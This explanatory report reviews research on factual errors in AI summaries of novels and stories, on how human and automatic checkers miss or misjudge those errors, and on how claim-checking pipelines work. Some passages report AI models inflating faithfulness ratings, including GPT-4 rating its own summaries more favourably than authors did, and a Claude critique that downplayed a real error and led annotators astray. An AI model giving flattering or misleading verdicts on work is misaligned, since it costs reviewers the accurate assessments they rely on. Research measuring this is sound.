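Knowing which part of a summary is most likely to contain errors would help readers decide what to check. Kim and colleagues don't report error rates by position in the summary, though anyone could calculate them from the published annotations. The available evidence on this question comes from much shorter documents.

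One experiment used sources of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, including Wikipedia articles, scientific papers and government reports. The researchers asked four small models, including Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o mini, for short summaries and for long ones of up to 2,000 words. A program split each summary into small facts, scored how well each part of the source supported each fact, and kept the highest score for each fact. The researchers then divided each summary into fifths and averaged the scores within each fifth.

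When Llama wrote long summaries of 7,000-token Wikipedia articles, the first four fifths of the summaries scored 0.74 on average and the last fifth scored 0.64. Llama's last fifth scored below the average of the rest for all four kinds of source and at all eight source lengths. Mistral 7B's long summaries showed little or no decline. The decline also doesn't seem to be a feature of summaries in general, since scores for human-written summaries of news articles dipped in the middle and recovered by the end.

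The researchers attribute the decline to the model attending more to what it has already written, and less to the source, as its text gets longer. Llama's attention to its own text was much higher by the last sentence, but Mistral's hardly changed. These findings fit the results but don't establish the cause. Merging chunk summaries nearly removed the decline, with an average of 0.77 for the first four fifths and 0.75 for the last fifth.

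Part of the decline may come from what models tend to put in a last sentence. In a summary of an article about the tennis player Sara Sorribes Tormo, the first sentence gave her nationality, birthplace and date of birth, and its facts averaged 0.92. The last sentence, which praised her unique blend of skill and said that she inspires current and aspiring players, averaged 0.47. No passage in the source supports that sentence, though most people would call it padding before they called it an error. The scoring method also penalizes any statement that draws on several passages at once, as a concluding sentence often does.

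*From Single to Multi*, which tested five models on summaries of several documents at once, also found that errors were more likely towards the end of a summary. People who examined over 700 points from those summaries traced most of the errors to ignored instructions or overly generic statements. One of the novel readers similarly complained that most of the sentences at the end of a summary were generalised and contained no substantial facts. The closing sentences of a book summary therefore probably deserve extra suspicion, but nobody seems to have measured whether errors are more common there in summaries of whole novels.

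### What about newer models?

No comparable human-checked error rates appear to exist for models released in 2025 or 2026. More recent studies of book summaries measure other things or use a program to judge the summaries.

*Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) used an automatic method, not human readers, to score summaries of novels sentence by sentence. It found frequent hallucinations in every model it tested. GPT-4o was the most faithful, and Llama 3.1 405B was more faithful than Claude, whose larger and smaller versions scored about the same. Sentences unrelated to any key fact of the story were the least faithful, especially in narrative material, which again suggests that filler is a source of errors. These models date from 2024, and the scores are only as reliable as the automatic method.

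*Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) tested the somewhat newer GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 25 well-known books, but a language model judged the summaries by comparing them instead of counting errors. *LongNovel* is more recent still, but researchers prompted a model to insert its errors, with separate instructions for eight types such as wrong numbers, reversed logic and invented events. The benchmark can therefore show how well models find errors, but not how many they make.

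*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* used human judges to compare summaries by five AI models with summaries by human writers. The human summaries beat each model's in 66% to 90% of comparisons. The judges rated them 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for faithfulness and informativeness on a five-point scale, but found the summaries by GPT and Claude more coherent. The human advantage in faithfulness and informativeness grew when the human summaries were newly written, so that no model could have seen them. People can therefore still see a difference in faithfulness in 2026, but the gap in ratings can't be converted into a share of false claims.

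Current models very likely do better on novels than the 91% that Claude 3 Opus reached in 2024, but how much better is unknown. At 95%, a summary with 23 claims would still contain about one flawed claim on average, while at 99%, about four in five summaries would contain none, if errors fell at random. Measuring the improvement would not be especially expensive, since the original study spent $5,200 on readers and $288 on generating the summaries. Newer models may have been trained on the original books or their reviews, so a new study would need recent novels and people who have already read them.

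## How many errors do human evaluators miss?

If the readers in *FABLES* missed some errors, the true error rates were higher than the published ones. Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *STORYSUMM*, using stories short enough for several groups of people to check the same summaries.

They collected 32 amateur stories from Reddit, averaging 767 words, or about three minutes' reading. Three AI models summarised each story in roughly a paragraph, which gave 96 summaries. Older models such as Claude 2 wrote 33 of them, and models that were new at the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, wrote the other 63.

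The share of summaries judged faithful depended heavily on who judged them. In a first comparison, Subbiah and colleagues had four workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and four from Upwork give each summary a single label. A summary passed if at least three of the four workers in a group accepted it as faithful. The Mechanical Turk workers passed 97% of the summaries and the Upwork workers 64%. When the researchers did the task themselves, they passed 45%. These figures seem to cover only the 33 summaries by older models. The researchers advise against using Mechanical Turk for this work.

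### Three searches for the same errors

The main study compared three protocols on all 96 summaries. In the first, three Upwork annotators who had passed a screening exercise judged every sentence and explained each rejection. A summary counted as unfaithful if at least two of them rejected the same sentence. Judging each sentence separately follows the advice of Krishna and colleagues to judge small pieces.

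In the second, three of the researchers acted as experts. Each labelled whole summaries, and then they discussed every disagreement until they settled on one label. This took about ten hours. Before the discussion, all three had agreed on only 46% of the summaries.

In the third, GPT-4 listed possible errors in each summary and was instructed not to answer that there were none. Three new Upwork annotators read the list, wrote down why they agreed or disagreed with each suggestion, and labelled the summary.

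The researchers then merged the results. They accepted every rejection from the first two groups, but checked those from the third group by hand and threw out the ones that weren't real errors.

| Protocol | Summaries rejected | Rejections kept after merging | Found by this group alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence by sentence | 35 | 35 | 2 |
| Experts | 43 | 43 | 4 |
| With GPT-4's suggestions | 65 | 50 | 6 |

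In the merged labels, 60 of the 96 summaries are unfaithful. The sentence-by-sentence annotators had found 35 of these, so merging lowered the share of summaries labeled faithful from 63.5% to 37.5%. The experts missed 17, and even the group with GPT-4's suggestions missed 10.

Some errors probably escaped all three groups. The experts rejected 24 of the 35 summaries that the sentence-by-sentence annotators had rejected, or 69%. If they also caught 69% of all unfaithful summaries, the 43 they rejected would imply about 63 unfaithful summaries in total. This rough estimate is probably low, because an error that one group overlooks is often hard for the other to spot too. On the other hand, nobody outside the project checked the rejections that the researchers accepted automatically, and a few may be wrong.

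### Why agreement is not accuracy

The sentence-by-sentence annotators agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.85. Annotators also agree when they all overlook the same detail, but most studies would still have treated these labels as the truth.

One of the overlooked errors comes from a story whose narrator invites a woman to dinner on Valentine's Day, kills her and eats her heart. ChatGPT's summary says that he prepares a meal for her, but he sets out only one plate, and the pasta he makes is to go with the heart. The story seems to support the summary at first, because he worries about not having started to cook and then makes the pasta. Only the experts noticed the error, which requires thinking back to the cooking after learning how the dinner ends.

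In another story, a woman with special powers comes down to the mortal world to test them. According to the summary, a gay man turns her down and calls her a Karen, but in the story, the man's husband calls her that. Only the annotators with GPT-4's suggestions caught this error.

The errors that every group caught were mostly about central events or plain facts, such as a summary that said a character gets 15 silver coins for a gold one, when the book says 3. The errors that some groups missed were more often small details or slight shifts in meaning. The experts did not always do better than the other groups. They passed a summary in which Jane forces Margot to throw some tracking devices out of a car window, although Jane throws them herself in the book. The sentence-by-sentence annotators caught that error.

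How a study combines its annotators' labels also affects how many errors it misses. Suppose each annotator has a 30% chance of noticing a subtle error, independently of the others. At least one of three will notice it 66% of the time, but two or more will do so only 22% of the time. A rule that requires two votes therefore discards most of the errors that someone noticed. If the annotators discuss their labels, one who has seen the error can show it to the other two. Goyal and colleagues had a similar problem when crowd workers marked coherence errors in summaries of books and films. Most of the marked errors were real, but each worker missed many, so the researchers kept every error that any of the three workers had marked.

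A majority rule protects against false alarms, and Subbiah and colleagues still recommend judging sentence by sentence when precision matters most. To find more errors, they recommend combining several protocols and groups of people.

People also miss errors outside fiction, though how often varies a lot between datasets. Zhang and colleagues used five language models to check summaries, and when all five marked a sentence as unfaithful, they were usually right. In one dataset, 40% of the summaries that people had labelled faithful contained such a sentence, but in another only 2% did.

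Evaluators may also miss a larger share of errors as models improve. Of the 15 summaries by older models that the sentence-by-sentence annotators rejected, all three annotators had caught the error in 9. For the newer models, all three had caught it in only 5 of 20. The two sets of models summarised different stories, which could explain some of the difference.

### How missed errors distort tests of checkers

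Researchers usually test automatic checkers against human labels, so a checker can be marked wrong for catching an error that people missed. Subbiah and colleagues scored several checkers against both the original sentence-by-sentence labels and the merged ones. The best checker overall used the method from *FABLES*, in which one model splits the summary into claims and GPT-4 judges each claim. The table gives balanced accuracy.

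| | Against the original labels | Against the merged labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, claim by claim | 67.1% | 65.3% |
| GPT-4, one question about the whole summary | 63.0% | 57.8% |
| Experts | 68.7% | 85.8% |

The experts found errors in 19 summaries that the annotators had passed. The original labels counted all 19 as mistakes by the experts, and the best checker was almost as good as the experts when judged by those labels.

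The merged labels have the opposite bias. They include every rejection by the experts, so the experts are never penalized for a false alarm, and the 20-point gap probably overstates their lead. It is clearer that the checker misses errors, since by the same labels about half of the summaries it passed were unfaithful.

Other checkers' results varied widely on the same 96 summaries. MiniCheck, a smaller model trained for this kind of checking, rated 18% of them faithful, while Mixtral rated 97% faithful when prompted to reason before answering. Measured against the original labels, UniEval, which needs a cut-off score, reached 68.9% balanced accuracy on the summaries used to set the cut-off and 45.4% on the rest.

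These models date from 2024 or earlier. *Agent-as-Judge for Factual Summarization of Long Narratives* (2025) tested a later checker on the same stories, but measured its correlation with human scores, so its result can't be compared with theirs. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, GPT-5 reached a balanced accuracy of 82.5% on sentences from summaries of short documents, after the researchers excluded doubtful cases. Short factual documents are probably easier to check than stories with a twist, so it is unclear how much of the improvement carries over to fiction.

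### Do authors catch more?

In *Reading Subtext*, Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked nine writers to judge AI summaries of their own unpublished stories, 25 in total. Few people know a story better than its author, and most of these writers also had a writing degree and earlier publications. No model could have seen the stories or any discussion of them. The longest story was just under 10,000 tokens.

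The writers rated each summary's faithfulness from 1 to 4, where 4 meant everything was correct. They gave a 4 to 44% of GPT-4's summaries, 30% of Claude 2.1's and 8% of Llama 2's. A writer needed 5 to 10 minutes to rate the summaries of one story. The researchers needed 60 to 90 minutes because they had to read the story first.

Seven of the writers later marked individual errors. Of the 104 faithfulness errors they marked, 39 were about what a character did and 23 about what a character felt. One summary said that a narrator decided to stay on a mountain top, but the writer had intended the line "The cold settled into me" to mean that the narrator died there.

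Even authors miss or discount some errors when they rate a whole summary. Summaries they rated 4 for faithfulness contained an average of 0.89 marked errors, about the same as those they rated 3. They rated the summaries before marking errors, so they may have noticed some errors only while marking, or noticed them earlier but thought them too small to matter. The second explanation would fit Zhang and colleagues' view that people call a summary faithful when it is mostly right.

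Language models gave the summaries higher faithfulness scores than the writers did. Claude gave 85% of the summaries a 4, compared with 27% from the writers. GPT-4 gave a 4 to 64% of its own summaries, while the writers gave a 4 to 44% of them.

Authors can misjudge summaries for a different reason: they know what they meant, which may not be what the text conveys. Another reader might reasonably think that the narrator on the mountain survived. Only the author judged each story's summaries, so the study can't distinguish the model's misreadings from ambiguities in the writing.

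### Does AI help people find more errors?

Annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions found more unfaithful summaries than either of the other groups. OpenAI had already tried a similar approach. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) trained a model to criticise summaries that covered one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting. It then asked people to find as many flaws as they could, with or without eight of the model's critiques.

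People with the critiques reported about 50% more flaws and took only slightly longer. Most of the flaws were minor, and most were missing content rather than false statements. For a stricter test, the researchers had people write deliberately misleading summaries, each with a flaw that was hard to spot. Evaluators found the intended flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with the critiques.

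The people who wrote the misleading summaries also judged whether the reported flaws were real. They accepted 73% of the flaws found without suggestions and 71% of those found with them, so the suggestions hardly reduced the quality of the reports. But the suggestions also led to more reports, so the number of invalid ones rose from roughly 0.23 to 0.39 per summary.

False alarms were a bigger problem in *STORYSUMM*. Annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions rejected 15 of the 36 summaries that were faithful according to the merged labels. In one story, a woman named Margaret curses a man through his daughter, Hope, and the summary calls Hope a victim of the curse. GPT-4 suggested that this was an error, and the annotators agreed because the curse was aimed at the father. But Hope says that Margaret cursed her to this life, so the summary is right. GPT-4 had to name possible errors even where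 there were none, which may explain part of the difference. OpenAI's evaluators also saw a score estimating how helpful each critique was.

Suggestions can also make people miss errors. In a smaller trial on the 33 summaries by older models, Subbiah and colleagues showed annotators a critique written by Claude. These annotators had a balanced accuracy of 49% against the merged labels, no better than guessing, while annotators without help scored 74%. In one case, Claude correctly noted that the summary had a character agree to go to rehab at the wrong point, but it called the error minor and concluded that the summary was consistent, so an annotator who trusted that conclusion would have accepted the summary. When annotators instead saw a possible error with arguments for and against it, they scored 63%, still worse than without help.

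More recent studies confirm that people rely too heavily on an AI's verdict. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind study, people checked sentences written by Gemini against the web. On 280 sentences where an AI checker was unsure, people were right 69.3% of the time without help and 73.3% with the search results and quotations that the AI had found. Also showing them the AI's reasoning and verdict did not significantly improve accuracy overall. It helped when the AI was right, but when the AI was wrong, people did worse than without help.

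Quotations avoided this trade-off only at first. As the same pool of raters gained practice, their unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. After that, quotations no longer helped, and showing raters the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate. Similarly, Krishna and colleagues found that highlighted passages sped up only the first few judgments of a summary.

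In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw a model's two most likely answers to a difficult question adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) found a weaker effect among people who corrected AI-made labels. They were slightly inclined to leave errors alone, which saved them work, and those who liked AI made fewer corrections than those who distrusted it.

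One way to limit this influence is to let people decide first. For *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, one annotator labelled each sentence and a second reviewed the label. Five language models then judged the sentences, and if any model disagreed with the human label, the annotators looked again. They could still give in to a model, but they had already formed their own view. The procedure also missed some errors, as the paper credits a further reviewer with correcting dozens of annotation errors.

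### When is an error only an interpretation?

People may have missed fewer errors than the merged labels imply, because some of the "errors" are arguably reasonable readings of a story. In one story in *STORYSUMM*, a girl tells a stray terrier "I'll see you tomorrow" with such feeling that he concludes his name is Tomorrow. The summary calls him a terrier named Tomorrow. Only the experts rejected the summary, and their reason was that readers can tell the dog is mistaken. But the summary could be telling the story from the dog's point of view.

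The objection has some force, but 25 of the 60 unfaithful summaries would have to contain nothing worse than a debatable reading to bring the share of faithful summaries from 37.5% back to the original 63.5%. If 10 did, the share would rise to 48%. The error in the Karen example is not debatable, since the story states who says what.

In *Is the Top Still Spinning?*, Subbiah, Kim and colleagues (2025) used the same summaries to examine the objection. Two of the researchers read the annotators' disagreements and marked which sentences were open to interpretation, including most of the unfaithful ones. In one story, strange figures take a man away in a beam of light, and the summary says that aliens abduct him. Many readers would agree, but the story never says what the figures are.

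In most of these cases, the summary's wording created the ambiguity, not the story. The writer of the alien story left the matter open, but the summary gave one answer. A model could avoid the dispute by using "strange figures". The objection is weaker as a result, because a summary that turns a hint into a fact changes the story, even if many readers would make the same guess.

Annotators also disagree about summaries written by people. When graduate students summarised 15 of the stories, all three annotators agreed on 76% of the sentences, compared with 73% for AI summaries of the same stories. That difference is small enough to be due to chance.

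The follow-up study also tried to separate disagreement caused by ambiguous wording from disagreement caused by carelessness. Claude 3.5 wrote clear versions of ambiguous sentences and ambiguous versions of clear ones. All three annotators agreed on 56% of the sentences meant to be clear and 27% of those meant to be ambiguous, so ambiguous wording does cause disagreement. But the researchers attributed many of the disagreements on the other 44% of the sentences meant to be clear to annotator error.

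They propose having a model rewrite any sentence that is ambiguous or wrong, and measuring how much it changes. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this, agreement rose by 21 percentage points. The rewrite also shows a reader what was wrong, which a label doesn't. However, the method would treat a plain mistake and a bold interpretation alike if both needed the same amount of rewriting.

Another option is to give doubtful cases their own labels. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* has one for sentences that need outside knowledge to verify, such as a summary that says Jack Nicklaus won the Masters golf tournament when the article says only that he collected a green jacket. About 9% of sentences got this label. Fewer than 1% were ambiguous, meaning that different readings would lead to different labels. The summaries were of short, mostly factual texts, and ambiguous sentences would presumably be much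 more common in summaries of fiction, where writers often leave things open on purpose.

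## How does an automatic checker test a claim against a whole book?

Most automatic checkers divide the work much as Kim and colleagues divided it for their human readers. Given a summary and the book, a checker goes through five steps:

1. Split the summary into claims.
2. Decontextualise each claim, so that it makes sense on its own.
3. Find the parts of the book that bear on the claim.
4. Judge whether they support it.
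5. Combine the verdicts into a result for the whole summary.

A mistake at any step can lead to a wrong verdict. For example, Mixtral falsely claimed that Roman Kitt in *Divine Rivals* is under pressure from his father to join the family business. In the book, his father bribes people to get him his dream job. The false claim comes at the end of a long sentence that also describes Roman as an excellent storyteller who shares a complicated background with Iris.

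### Splitting the summary

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) pioneered this procedure in *FActScore*, checking AI-written biographies against Wikipedia. They split each biography into atomic facts, short sentences that each convey one piece of information. Whole sentences were too coarse, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. Biographies of roughly 110 to 155 words yielded 26 to 41 atomic facts on average. A biography's score is the share of its facts that Wikipedia supports, just as Krishna and colleagues average over clauses.

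The score assumes that nobody would dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict or repeat itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies because they roughly meet these conditions. Novels often don't, since a narrator may lie and a character who is alive in chapter 3 may be dead by chapter 30.

In the *Divine Rivals* example, GPT-4 made the end of Mixtral's sentence a separate claim and moved Roman's storytelling into the claim before it. The remark about a complicated background was left out of both claims and the one that follows, so a checker that tests only the extracted claims can't catch an error in it.

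Splitting too finely causes a different problem. A splitter that produced smaller claims might also have extracted "Roman Kitt is under pressure from his father". According to Claude's summary of the same novel, Roman's father arranged his engagement, so a checker could well accept the shorter claim. One false statement would then count as one correct claim and one incorrect claim.

In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) tried several methods of splitting text into claims on the same set of biographies by 12 models. Existing methods produced from 20.2 to 32.9 claims per biography, as Gunjal and Durrett (2024) report in *Molecular Facts*. The FActScore changed with the method. Wanner and colleagues' invented sentence "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic" shows how far apart the scores can be. Babbage was English and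 not a food critic.

| Claims taken from the sentence | Supported | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematician; philosopher; French; food critic | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| French mathematician; philosopher and food critic | 0 of 2 | 0% |
| Mathematician | 1 of 1 | 100% |

To compare splitters, Wanner and colleagues count how many of the resulting claims the original sentence supports. Their own method, which breaks sentences down into single properties and relations, came first with 42.3 per biography. Huang (2025), in *DecMetrics*, objects that a splitter could raise this count by repeating a fact in different words. Huang proposes testing whether the claims together imply the original text, what share of them the text implies, and how varied they are. For the last test, a program groups claims that mean the same and computes

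entropy = −Σ P(C) log P(C)

where P(C) is the share of claims in group C. With natural logarithms, four claims that each state a different fact score 1.39. If two of the four repeat each other, the score falls to 1.04.

Huang also points out that a splitter can hide an error by correcting it. If a text gives the wrong date of birth and the splitter writes the right one, the checker will find support for the claim and mark the text's date as correct. GPT-4 did something similar in *FABLES* when it added "initially" to the claim about Iris and Roman's letters.

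### How much context should a claim carry?

A claim needs enough context for a checker to look it up. GPT-4 put Roman's full name into the claim about his father, but it did not always include such detail. One claim it extracted from GPT-4 Turbo's summary of *Divine Rivals* begins "Their relationship evolves" and doesn't name anyone, so a search would have few specific terms to match against the book.

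Even a name sometimes doesn't identify who a claim is about. In an example from Gunjal and Durrett, a text about the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson credits her with a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. Once the splitter has isolated this claim, a page about a different Ann Jansson could seem to confirm it. Adding "the Swedish footballer" prevents the mix-up. But if the claim also includes her date of birth and club, a checker may reject it just because the source omits one of them. Gunjal and Durrett therefore recommend "molecular facts", which include just enough detail to identify what the claim is about.

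Gunjal and Durrett tested the harm from adding too much context to claims from ChatGPT's answers. A model added context to the claims, then wrote articles that supported everything in an answer except one of the added details. With a loose rewriting prompt, 13.4% of all claims went from supported to unsupported, compared with 3.9% with a stricter prompt. Gunjal and Durrett inspected these changes and blamed excess context for 72.5% of them with the loose prompt and 43.8% with the stricter one, or about 10% and 2% of all claims. Real sources would probably cause fewer such errors, because these articles were written to leave out an added detail.

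Added descriptions are riskier in a novel, because characters and their relationships change. If a rewriter called Roman "Iris's rival", a judge given only a scene from after their wedding might reject the claim because of that description alone.

*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) keeps a claim's context but stores it separately. Each claim has a core (subject, relation and object), and any time, place or cause becomes a qualifier. The claim that an ex-boyfriend becomes a suspect because the murders were so meticulous would have the core "the ex-boyfriend becomes a suspect" and a qualifier for the cause. The judge sees both parts together, and if it rejects only the cause, the claim gets half credit.

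On 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, TriQua's scores correlated with human scores at 0.89 to 0.91, depending on which model ran the checks. Two older splitting methods came close, at 0.86 to 0.90. With current models, the choice of splitter may therefore matter less than the Babbage example suggests. But all this research used factual texts, in which causes and motives matter less than in a novel.

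### Finding the evidence

The simplest way to find evidence is a keyword search. Kim and colleagues used BM25, a standard formula for ranking passages. They cut each book into passages of up to 256 tokens and retrieved the five that best matched the claim. *Divine Rivals* has about 138,000 tokens, so the judge would receive less than 1% of it.

BM25 adds up a value for each word in the claim:

score = Σ weight(w) × f × (k + 1) ÷ (f + k × L)

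Here f is the number of times the word w occurs in the passage, and k controls how quickly further repetitions stop counting. L corrects for length and equals 1 for an average passage. The weight is higher for words that occur in fewer passages. If Roman's name occurs in 300 of the book's 538 passages and "business" occurs in five, the usual weighting makes "business" count about eight times as much as his name.

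This works well if the book discusses a family business, but the passage that refutes the claim is about bribes and a dream job, and it may contain none of the claim's rarer words. Many newer systems instead compare embeddings, lists of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. These systems can match passages with different wording, but they still look for passages that resemble the claim, and a passage that refutes the claim may not resemble it.

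A search can also fail when the evidence is spread across several passages. *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives the example of a claim that a company bought two startups in 2020 as part of its expansion into healthcare. One text may mention the first purchase, another the second and a third the reason, and a judge needs all three. In a novel, the evidence that a character slowly learns to trust people might come from twenty scenes in different chapters, and the search would return at most five of them.

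Claims about things that never happen are even harder to check. One summary of *Yellowface* included a made-up confrontation. A search for it would still return five passages, because the search returns the best matches, however poor. No single passage could prove a correct claim that the confrontation never takes place.

Even on Wikipedia, identifying an unsupported claim can require reading the whole page. Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported facts from PerplexityAI, a model with a search engine, and found that 7 could be identified only by reading the entire page. For instance, PerplexityAI listed *Cleopatra* among Julia Faye's notable films, but her page doesn't mention it.

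#### Giving the model the whole book

A checker can skip the search by putting the whole book into the model's context window along with the claim. The model then has all the text needed to determine that a confrontation never happens, though it may still make mistakes by missing part of that text. Kim and colleagues tried this on seven books with two models. About 75% of the false claims that the models accepted required combining several pieces of evidence, compared with 62.8% of all false claims about those books.

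At 2024 prices, whole-book checking was also expensive. Running 723 claims through Claude 3 Opus cost about $1,070, or $1.48 a claim. At 24 claims a summary, that is about $36, nearly as much as the $40 that Kim and colleagues paid a human reader. Putting several claims in one prompt would reduce the cost, but the model would have to keep track of them all at once.

*SagaScale* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared searching a book with giving the model the whole text, using 1,124 questions about 103 novels. In one set-up, a single search returned three passages of 512 tokens. In another, the model worked as an agent, choosing what to look for next, and could search up to eight times. When the book fitted into the model's context window, giving it the whole text beat the single search by 10.9 percentage points on average and the agent by 4.4.

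The best agent answered 64.8% of the questions correctly. GPT-4.1 and the Gemini 2.5 models, which have million-token context windows, all did better when given the whole book. The test favours searching in one respect, because its questions are about things that are in the novel, while a checker also has to deal with events that a summary invented.

#### Searching more than once

Some newer systems use agents to check claims about novels. In *MiA-Signature* (2026), an agent decides whether the passages it has found are enough. If they aren't, it rewrites its query and a short description of the relevant storyline, which guides the next search. For the claim about Roman, a first search might find scenes with his father, and a second could look for how Roman got his job. *Is Progressive Disclosure All You Need for Long-Context Agents?* (2026) gives agents the book as a text file and has them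 answer questions from it.

More searching doesn't always help. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) tested an agent that could request a second search, using general claims rather than claims about fiction. Accuracy rose from 38.1% to 47.6% on one set but fell from 60.0% to 56.4% on a set of climate claims. When given the right evidence, the same model reached 87.3% and 70.9%, respectively. Each set had only about 60 claims, so the fall could easily be chance, but the agent clearly missed a lot of evidence on the first set. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) cites earlier findings that small models tend to repeat nearly the same query, and that forcing them to search more raises the cost without improving accuracy.

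Agents can also search too little. In *EAVer* (2026), an agent rates its confidence in each claim and searches only if it is unsure about at least one claim in a group. This would be risky for a new novel, because a false claim as plausible as the one about Roman might never prompt a search.

For summaries made by hierarchical merging, VeriTrail works backwards through the merges, level by level, from the summaries that were combined into the final one to the text of the book. At each level, a model selects relevant sentences by number, and a program discards any number that doesn't match a sentence, so the model cannot invent a quotation. If the summaries support the claim about Roman but the chunks of the book they were made from don't, the error probably arose when those chunks were summarised.

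VeriTrail users also choose how many negative verdicts in a row end the search. Stopping after the first one saves work, but VeriTrail may then reject a claim whose support is further down the tree.

### Judging the claim

Many checkers use entailment models for this step, which estimate whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Their training data consist mostly of pairs of single sentences, and Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, found that the models fail on documents of 50 sentences or more. In one of their examples, a model gave a 91% probability that a document of only four sentences supported a summary whose last sentence had no basis in the document.

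Their solution was to compare every sentence of the document with every sentence of the summary. For the same example, the model estimated these probabilities of support:

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Document sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
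| Highest | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The simpler version of SummaC averages the highest values, which gives 0.67. The unsupported third sentence now stands out.

Later entailment models read longer passages. AlignScore compares each summary sentence with chunks of about 350 tokens and keeps the highest score (*Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency*, 2024). *MiniCheck* (2024) trains small models on documents in which each fact follows only from two sentences combined. Removing one of those sentences creates an example of an unsupported claim. This teaches the model to combine sentences, but the documents average fewer than 200 words. MiniCheck did about as well as GPT-4 on short texts at a four-hundredth of the cost, without needing sentences to be split into smaller claims. A later 7-billion-parameter version takes chunks of about 32,000 tokens.

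Keeping only the highest score is risky with a whole book. *Divine Rivals* splits into about 390 chunks of 350 tokens. If each chunk independently had a 0.5% chance of wrongly appearing to support a false claim, at least one would do so 86% of the time. With five chunks of 32,000 tokens and the same error rate, the figure would be 2.5%, though a model may well make more mistakes on longer chunks. Keeping only the highest score also prevents the checker from combining evidence from two chunks. MiniCheck assumes that one document is enough to support any true claim, which was reasonable for its test data but often isn't for a novel.

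Prompted language models can read all the retrieved passages at once. In FActScore, the prompt consists of the passages, the claim and the question "True or False?". The passages need enough context to be clear. When Kim and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo only the quotations that readers had chosen, it recognised faithful claims less well than it did with BM25 passages, probably in part because the quotations often used pronouns instead of names. To provide context, VeriTrail gives the judge model the full chunk around each selected sentence.

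The verdict also depends on the checker's instructions. The prompt in *Mindscape-Aware Retrieval Augmented Generation for Improved Long Context Understanding* (2025) counts a statement as false if any part of it is false. VeriTrail has a third verdict for ambiguous evidence, and it rejects a claim if it finds no evidence. The prompt in *ClueWeaver* (2026) covers both claims about novels and multiple-choice questions. For answer options, it has the opposite rule, that missing evidence doesn't prove an option wrong.

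If a search found nothing about the Kitt family business, VeriTrail's rule would correctly reject the claim about Roman, even without finding the bribes. A model that applied ClueWeaver's rule to claims might accept it. But VeriTrail's rule would also reject a true claim whenever the search missed the passage that supports it.

### Combining the verdicts

The usual way to combine verdicts is to report the share of claims that the checker accepts, which lets opposite mistakes cancel out. If a summary has 24 claims, two of them false, a checker that misses one false claim and wrongly flags one true claim will still report the correct 22 out of 24. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT was better than a smaller model at judging individual facts, but most of its mistakes were in the same direction, accepting unsupported facts. The smaller model, combined with a second test, came closer to the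 human scores for two of the three systems whose biographies they checked. A checker can therefore be good at estimating how faithful a model's summaries are overall but bad at finding the errors in any one of them.

Under the strict rule, one bad claim makes the whole summary unfaithful, so the checker's mistakes can't cancel out in this way. A single false alarm is enough to mark a faithful summary as unfaithful. The table shows what would happen to completely faithful summaries of 24 claims, about the average in *FABLES*, if mistakes were independent.

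| Faithful claims wrongly flagged | Faithful summaries wrongly rejected |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | 5% |
| 1% | 21% |
| 2% | 38% |
| 5% | 71% |

Now suppose that one of the 24 claims is false, and that the checker catches 60% of false claims and wrongly flags 5% of true ones. It would reject this summary 88% of the time, but it would also reject 71% of summaries whose 24 claims are all true. It would often reject the flawed summary because of a true claim and miss the false one.

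Requiring two flagged claims before rejecting a summary would reduce wrongful rejections to 34% of faithful summaries, but the checker would then reject only 54% of summaries with a single false claim. A checker that rejects a summary for even one flagged claim could wrongly flag only about one true claim in 470 if it is to wrongly reject no more than 5% of faithful summaries.

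## How well do automatic checkers catch the errors that models really make?

Kim and colleagues tested automatic checkers on seven of the *FABLES* books, each short enough to fit in a model's input in full. Readers had labelled 654 of the claims about these books faithful and 69 unfaithful. The researchers left out another 143 claims that readers had called partly supported or impossible to verify, so the test was easier than checking a real summary.

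Each checker judged one claim at a time. The experiment dates from early 2024 and varied the evidence that came with the claim.

| Checker | Evidence | F1, faithful claims | F1, unfaithful claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | None | 0.305 | 0.167 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Readers' quotations | 0.675 | 0.259 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Five passages found with BM25 | 0.779 | 0.249 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Whole book | 0.932 | 0.386 |
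| Claude 3 Opus | Whole book | 0.955 | 0.582 |

A program that flagged every claim would score 0.174 on unfaithful claims. GPT-4 Turbo did no better without evidence, and only a little better with retrieved passages. A program that passed every claim would score 0.950 on faithful claims while catching no errors. GPT-4 Turbo with the whole book scored lower, and Claude 3 Opus scored only 0.005 higher.

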